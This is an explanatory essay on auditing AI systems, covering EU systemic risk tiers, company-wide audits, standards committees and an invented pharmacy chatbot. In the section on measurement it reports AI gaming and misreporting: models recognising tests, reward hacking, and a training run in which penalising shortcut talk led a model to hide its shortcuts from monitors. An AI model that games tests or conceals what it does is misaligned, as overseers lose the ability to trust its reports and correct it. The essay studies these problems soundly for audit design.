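Testing the model on medical questions would reveal none of these faults. Yet audits that claim to cover a whole system often measure only the model. Davis and colleagues cite an audit of melanoma-diagnosis systems that used only model-level measures, such as sensitivity (the share of real melanomas that the model detects). A hospital would also need to know whether doctors see the result in time and what they do if they disagree with it.

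Qualities specific to integration were rare in the 58 documents. Compatibility between parts appeared in 10.3% of them, completeness in 8.6%, and oversight, meaning clear authority over decisions, in 6.9%. By comparison, technical performance appeared in 69%.

Limited access explains part of this gap. Nearly three quarters of the audits were internal, and only about a quarter of the documents discussed direct involvement by outside vendors. When audits did cover general-purpose models, they usually assessed the model and its use separately, and the developer and the company using it rarely worked together. The pharmacy may therefore know that the agent confuses units but be unable to find out why, while the developer, which could investigate, never hears about the problem.

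The review's searches predate most of today's agents, and only 29.3% of its documents cover general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems, so newer audits may do better. But the faults have probably become more common, since agents connect to more tools than chatbots do.

### The EU's systemic risk tiers

A model developer cannot use refund limits to control risk, because its customers decide which tools to connect. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, starts from what a model can do. Developers can use the voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

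Developers who sign this chapter must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the developer defines systemic risk tiers. A tier must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and can also include its tendencies or a risk estimate. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For other systemic risks, the developer can use different acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

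The developer must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and it must include a safety margin. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must take measures such as adding safeguards or holding back the model.

An invented developer might define its tiers for cyberattacks with 100 exercises in breaking into a defended network.

| Tier | Exercises solved | Consequence |
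|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 20 | General release with ordinary safeguards |
| 2 | 20 to 59 | Access only for vetted security companies |
| 3 | 60 or more | No release until the developer has stronger safeguards |

With a safety margin of five exercises, the developer would treat a model that solves at least 15 of the 100 exercises as tier 2 and keep one that solves 14 in tier 1. But if the exercises are a random sample of such tasks, a score of 14 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of about 21%, which is above the 20% threshold. The margin is slightly too small to cover chance variation alone, and it is also supposed to cover weaknesses in the testing and improvements that users later make to the model. This developer needs a wider margin or more exercises.

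A capability tier is only indirectly connected to the people who might be harmed. The assessor imagines an attacker, works out which steps the attacker would need help with, and tests whether the model can provide it. This makes sense for cyberattacks, where the victim could be any hospital with an old server and nobody could list all the patients. It is less suitable for manipulation, because a model that persuades few adults in a general sample may be far more persuasive to a lonely teenager. A tier based on the average would miss this, just as an overall cut-off rate misses what happens to applicants who stammer.

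The larger problem is that the developer chooses the tiers. The hypothetical developer could have set the first boundary at 40 exercises and released a model that solves 30. The code would require it to justify that boundary, and the EU's AI Office could challenge the justification. An auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its own tiers would find nothing wrong, much as auditors accepted Facebook's own definition of "without undue delay".

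Models can sometimes recognise a test, which weakens criteria based on their behaviour in tests. Criteria that depend on other software, such as a payment system's refund limit, do not have this weakness.

### Auditing the whole company

A model can also cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it. Thieves could steal it, or the company's own staff could give it too much access to internal systems. Criteria written for a product would not cover either risk. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed audits of entire companies that develop frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

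These audits would cover four areas: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. In each, auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. They would need to interview staff and see confidential material, including training processes and decision records. One criterion might be that no employee can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without a second person's approval.

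Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be able to define metrics and criteria themselves. This would address the main weakness of the EU's tiers, since an auditor could reject a boundary of 40 exercises as too lenient. It would also give auditors more power, and companies would want to know the criteria before the audit starts. Auditors could publish the boundary in advance but keep the exercises secret, so companies can't train their models to solve them.

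Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can provide.

| Level | What it adds | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | An assessment mainly of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader assessment of company-wide risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
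| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions that the auditor takes for granted, and fuller coverage of the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels measure the strength of the evidence, so a careless company could receive an AAL-2 audit that concludes its security is terrible. A company that advertises "audited at AAL-2" without publishing the conclusion tells its customers very little about its security. Even an audit at the level recommended for leading developers cannot rule out that the company deceived its auditors about something important.

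Audits of this kind would also expire sooner than an annual certificate. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They would examine slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically. Each finding would list its assumptions and lapse when one of them no longer holds. AIUC-1 instead combines an annual audit with quarterly tests, so a model that changes the day after a test could run for three months before outsiders test it again. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

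Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. For AIUC-1, AIUC still accredits the auditors itself. Two of the paper's many authors work for AIUC, including one of its founders, although the paper notes that most authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

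## Why can a system that passes its audit still harm people?

Suppose the invented pharmacy's chatbot meets every criterion on doses and emergencies. It also greets customers with a summary of recent questions from their account, and many families share an account. A man who opens the chat to ask about cough syrup learns that his wife has asked about emergency contraception. The auditor made no mistake, but none of the criteria covered what household members can learn about each other.

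A system that passes its audit can also harm people if the auditee improves a measurement without making anyone safer, if the auditor checks documents instead of what happens in practice, or if the system changes after the audit.

### Risks that never became criteria

Who writes the criteria affects whether anyone raises a risk like the shared account. Standards committees write them for the EU AI Act, the non-profit ForHumanity writes them for its certification schemes, and companies such as AIUC and Eticas write their own. A company can add a criterion within weeks, while a European committee takes years. However, the company needs customers who will pay for the result, and the committee's standards carry more legal weight.

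The private standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards, in June 2021. Its working groups draft the standards, and national standards bodies vote on them. Seven European Commission officials observe the work but do not draft or vote. The Commission can refuse to endorse a finished standard that falls short of the law, but it may not interfere with the technical content of one that meets the legal requirements. So if the law mentions a risk only in general terms, someone on the committee has to bring up the specific version of it.

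Outsiders have trouble finding out who is on the committee, JTC 21. When the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it had no documents showing them. The group put together its own sample of participants, of whom 13 (9%) represented civil society and 23 (16%) came from academia, according to *Big tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The article adds that the organisations EU law recognises as representing societal interests have no vote. JTC 21 surveyed its participants in spring 2025. ETUC, the trade union confederation that runs the committee's newsletter on inclusiveness, reports 146 replies from 195 eligible people, but the replies may not be representative.

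Civil society groups struggle to take part in standard-setting even when they are welcome. Most of the experts consulted for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) described the barriers as prohibitive, citing the time required, the opaque and complex process, and the dominance of industry. Groups can also take part through national committees, but a survey in the European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024) found that 8 of 14 member states had no office or contact person to help small companies, societal groups or academics do so. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes a similar imbalance in AI standard-setting worldwide, which also affects small companies and many delegations from the Global South.

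Developing a standard takes a lot of time. The draft standard on quality management, for example, failed a vote in January 2026 because too few national members supported it, and the enquiry produced 1,288 comments. The committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London to deal with the disputed ones. A large software company can easily send a specialist to such a meeting, but a charity for people who stammer, with four employees, probably cannot, even if it knows of a risk that nobody at the meeting has thought of.

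Critics of this process fear regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules that are supposed to restrain it. The numbers alone do not prove capture, because companies know how their systems work, and a committee without them might write criteria that nobody could meet. Proving it would require showing which risks the companies' experts kept out of the drafts, which is difficult because the committee's minutes are not public. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission defended the process by saying that the standards bodies' code of conduct includes transparency and that participants are reminded of the code at the start of every meeting. This is a weak answer to the critics because neither measure lets them read the minutes.

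Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions do their work. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

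Several proposals aim to improve participation. CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024) plans webinars, workshops and performance indicators. Corporate Europe Observatory wants the public to see experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, minutes and working documents. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, goes further and proposes barring standards bodies from defining ethical values or fundamental rights.

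Publishing affiliations should come first because it would cost little and show which groups are missing. Getting those groups to take part would also require paying for their time and travel, and preferably giving them a vote. BEUC's proposal would return the most political questions to elected lawmakers, but someone would still have to turn the lawmakers' answers into criteria, and many of the risks would become visible only then.

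### A standing board

Even a balanced committee cannot write criteria for a risk that does not exist yet. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin et al., 2025) argues that fixed standards for AI go out of date too quickly to be safe. In less than a year, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's underlying model and added the ability to process and generate images. A standard written for the original version would have covered little of this.

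The risk can also change while the model stays the same. Developers originally assumed that models that only produce text could not carry out multi-step projects. In early 2023, programs such as AutoGPT connected several copies of a model and had them pursue plans. The models had not been tested for this because nobody had used them that way before.

Manheim and colleagues therefore propose a permanent board that keeps revising the standards for AI audits. Their model is financial accounting, where companies and auditors can ask the Financial Accounting Standards Board for guidance on new questions. An AI board could similarly decide that a test was obsolete or that a new capability required an extra one. Developers, auditors and regulators would sit on the board, and people harmed by AI systems would have a continuing say. The board would combine broad principles, such as openness about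 training, with detailed rules that it could change quickly.

One objection is that auditees need to know the criteria in advance, and a board that could change them during an audit could do so to suit a favoured company. The board can avoid this by fixing the criteria before each audit and applying any revision to the next one. A board that expects dangerous new capabilities would also need an emergency procedure for changing the criteria sooner, and would have to publish its reasons for using it.

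Capture is a more serious problem, because companies would have an active role on the board and those with the most staff could dominate it as they could a committee. Manheim and colleagues concede that a board would not by itself solve this. They leave the board's funding and structure to a coalition of companies, auditors and public bodies, although these choices would largely determine whether the board is independent.

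Updating a standard quickly is not enough either. AIUC updates its standard every quarter, but this doesn't address its conflicts of interest. A board's main advantage would be that people outside the companies could report a new risk to it and get a public answer. In the case of the shared pharmacy account, the wife could report what happened, and the board would have to add a criterion or explain why it had not.

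### Better numbers, same harm

A criterion can cover the right risk and still fail if the auditee improves the measurement without reducing the harm. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a clear example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training through a shortcut its developers did not want, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem the program was for.

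Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they sometimes mention a shortcut there. In one small training run, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to this written reasoning. Google then analysed what had changed by the end of training.

| What Google measured | Change during the run |
|---|---|
| Words related to shortcuts in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
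| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

An auditor who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement, even though the solutions contained more signs of shortcuts than before. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

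A simple formula shows how this happens:

failures that the auditor sees = all failures × share that is visible

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, matching the 26% increase in signs of shortcuts in its solutions. It would have mentioned 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126. The auditor would see mentions fall by 10%, while hidden shortcuts rose from 11 to 46.

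The remedy is to avoid using whatever the auditor reads to train the model. Here, the developer would have to stop penalising the model for what it writes in its reasoning. Manheim and colleagues had already warned that a company that repeatedly tests its models against simple audits could teach them to deceive.

People can exploit a measurement too. If the pharmacy paid its vendor a bonus for reducing complaints about the chatbot, the vendor could move the complaint form to a page that nobody visits. Manheim and colleagues also give the example of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark to which OpenAI had secret access. They point out that such access can make a benchmark misleading even if the company never trains on the questions, for instance because it can pick the model version that happens to score best on them.

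An auditor can estimate what share of failures reviewers notice by planting some. Suppose a pharmacist reviewing a chatbot's conversations finds 12 dangerous replies that the chatbot wrote and 20 of the 50 that the auditor secretly added. If the planted replies were about as hard to spot as the real ones, she notices 40% of dangerous replies, so the chatbot probably wrote closer to 30 (12 ÷ 0.4). Repeating this every year would show whether the chatbot is getting safer or its mistakes are getting harder to notice.

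A numerical limit can make a system worse. Manheim and colleagues cite Shorrock's Law of Limits, according to which a limit tends to become a target. A vendor whose chatbot does far better than its limit could switch to a cheaper model that barely passes. To prevent this, a criterion could require the vendor to justify any significant deterioration, even within the limit.

### Audits of paperwork

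Suppose another of the pharmacy's criteria requires staff to be able to switch off the chatbot. The auditor finds a written procedure and training certificates for all 40 pharmacists. At two o'clock one morning, the chatbot starts recommending a recalled product. The pharmacist on duty remembers the training but cannot switch off the chatbot because they do not have the password.

The accounting scholar Michael Power helps to explain why audits come to rely on such records. Verma and colleagues quote his description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". In his account, the parties have to agree on what counts as acceptable knowledge and create an organisation that can supply it. A pharmacist's ability to act in an emergency is hard to inspect, so the pharmacy creates training certificates that are easy to inspect. Auditors may then check the certificates instead of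 the ability, and the audit becomes a ritual that both sides know how to perform.

Verma and colleagues also quote Brian Pentland, a scholar of organisations, who wrote that auditing turns something untrustworthy into "a form that auditors and the public can be comfortable with". This comfort can be justified, as when investors rely on properly audited accounts, but it can also come from seeing a certificate without asking what it covered.

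Critics call it "audit washing" when an organisation uses an audit to look accountable without changing what it does. Manheim and colleagues call a similar practice safety-washing, and believe internal audits easily turn into it. They cite other industries as warnings, including chocolate production and mining, where companies under competitive pressure did the minimum and used audits to protect their reputations. The first audits under the Digital Services Act had a related weakness, because auditors mainly checked whether platforms had documented how they assess the broadest risks.

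Manheim and colleagues want auditors to report every failure they find, even if the company fixes it before release. Otherwise the company can submit an unsafe system, let the auditor find the faults, fix those particular faults and publish a clean report. Customers would not learn that the company's own checks had missed the faults, and other developers would not learn about the faults or the fixes.

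Companies may respond by showing auditors less, which would make the audits worse. Manheim and colleagues partly address this by treating an internal record with no failures as suspicious, because a responsible company finds some failures itself and its auditor should expect to see reports of them. They also accept that auditors may need to sign confidentiality agreements to get full access to a company's engineers, but they want the agreements to be public so that readers know what the auditor could not write about.

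They also recommend auditing a company's governance and safety culture, including its risk registers, procedures for raising concerns and documentation of how it responded. This could easily make the original problem worse, because companies would produce more of the documents that Power warned about. Their suggestion to survey employees is more promising, since a company cannot write the answers itself, although managers could still pressure staff.

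The most reliable way to check a documented procedure is to ask someone to carry it out. The pharmacy's auditor could arrive at night and ask the pharmacist on duty to switch off the chatbot. This takes a few minutes and would have revealed the missing password. An auditor cannot test every procedure this way, but should test the ones that protect people from the worst harms.

### After the verdict

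The two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed had valid safety certificates despite the changes to their control software. AI systems change far more often than aircraft do, and people find new uses for them without telling the auditor. For example, a pharmacy's customers might start asking its chatbot about medicines for their dogs.

An audit scheme can respond with an expiry date, with regular re-testing or with a new review after an incident.

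| | What starts the new examination | What it catches best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The certificate runs out | Slow changes, such as new staff, suppliers or laws | Any harm before that date |
| Re-testing | A fixed interval, such as three months | Changes in behaviour that the test covers | New uses, such as questions about dogs |
| Incident review | A report that someone has suffered harm, or nearly did | Risks that nobody expected | Harms that nobody reports |

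For re-testing, the delay depends on how often the auditor tests and how good the test is. Suppose a fault appears at a random time, the auditor tests every T months, and each test has an independent chance q of finding the fault. Then:

average delay = T × (1/q − 1/2)

If each test has a 50% chance of finding the fault, quarterly tests find it after 4.5 months on average, and annual tests after 18 months. These averages depend on the auditor writing new test messages each time. If the same 200 messages didn't reveal the fault in March, they probably won't in June, and testing often will help very little.

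An incident review starts only after people have suffered harm. If 2% of the customers the chatbot misleads report it, and the scheme opens a review after three reports, the chatbot will mislead an average of 3 ÷ 0.02 = 150 people before the review starts. The scheme could lower this number by opening a review after one report of serious harm and by making such harm easier to report. Many customers will never realise that the chatbot misled them, so the pharmacy also needs to look for cases itself.

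A sensible scheme would use all three, since each covers something the others miss. It should also require the reviewer to ask whether the incident calls for a new criterion. If the chatbot recommends a toxic dose of a human painkiller for a dog, and the vendor fixes only that answer, the next audit will still contain no questions about animals.

Manheim and colleagues warn against relying on incidents alone. For some kinds of misuse, such as help with biological weapons, safeguards have to be in place before anyone can prove that the danger is real. An audit scheme for such risks has to include re-testing a model when its surroundings change, for example when new biological design tools appear that it could use, even if the developer has changed nothing.

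### Do audits reduce harm?

Manheim and colleagues write that auditing does not in itself reduce risk. It does so only if someone acts on the findings, such as a regulator, a customer or the company's own engineers. The figures from the two main legal schemes do not show whether this happens often enough to make people safer. The studies of New York's law counted published audits and impact ratios, and KPMG counted auditors' opinions on online platforms, but none of these figures shows how many people a system harmed before and after its audit.

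Comparing audited companies with unaudited ones would be a misleading way to judge whether audits reduce harm, because careful companies are probably more willing to pay for an audit. Their systems might do less harm even without one.

Counting incident reports can make a system look more harmful when it has become safer. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot harms 100 people a year, and 20 of them report it. After an audit, the pharmacy improves the chatbot and adds a clear complaint button. The chatbot now harms 60 people a year, a 40% drop, but half of them report it, so the number of reports rises by 50%, to 30.

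A regulator could get a better answer by choosing at random which of 200 pharmacies to audit this year and which to audit next year. Researchers posing as customers would then put the same kinds of questions to all the chatbots, without telling the auditors what they asked. Suppose the chatbots normally give dangerous replies 6% of the time, and audits reduce this to 4%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of conversations needed in each group is:

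n ≈ 7.85 × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,860

That is about 19 conversations per pharmacy, which is affordable. But many pharmacies would use the same vendor's chatbot, so their results would not be independent, and the researchers would need more conversations and more vendors. If a vendor fixed a fault that an auditor had found, the unaudited pharmacies would also get the fix, and the comparison would show no effect even though customers everywhere were safer. So the regulator should randomise by vendor where it can, even though there are far fewer vendors than pharmacies.
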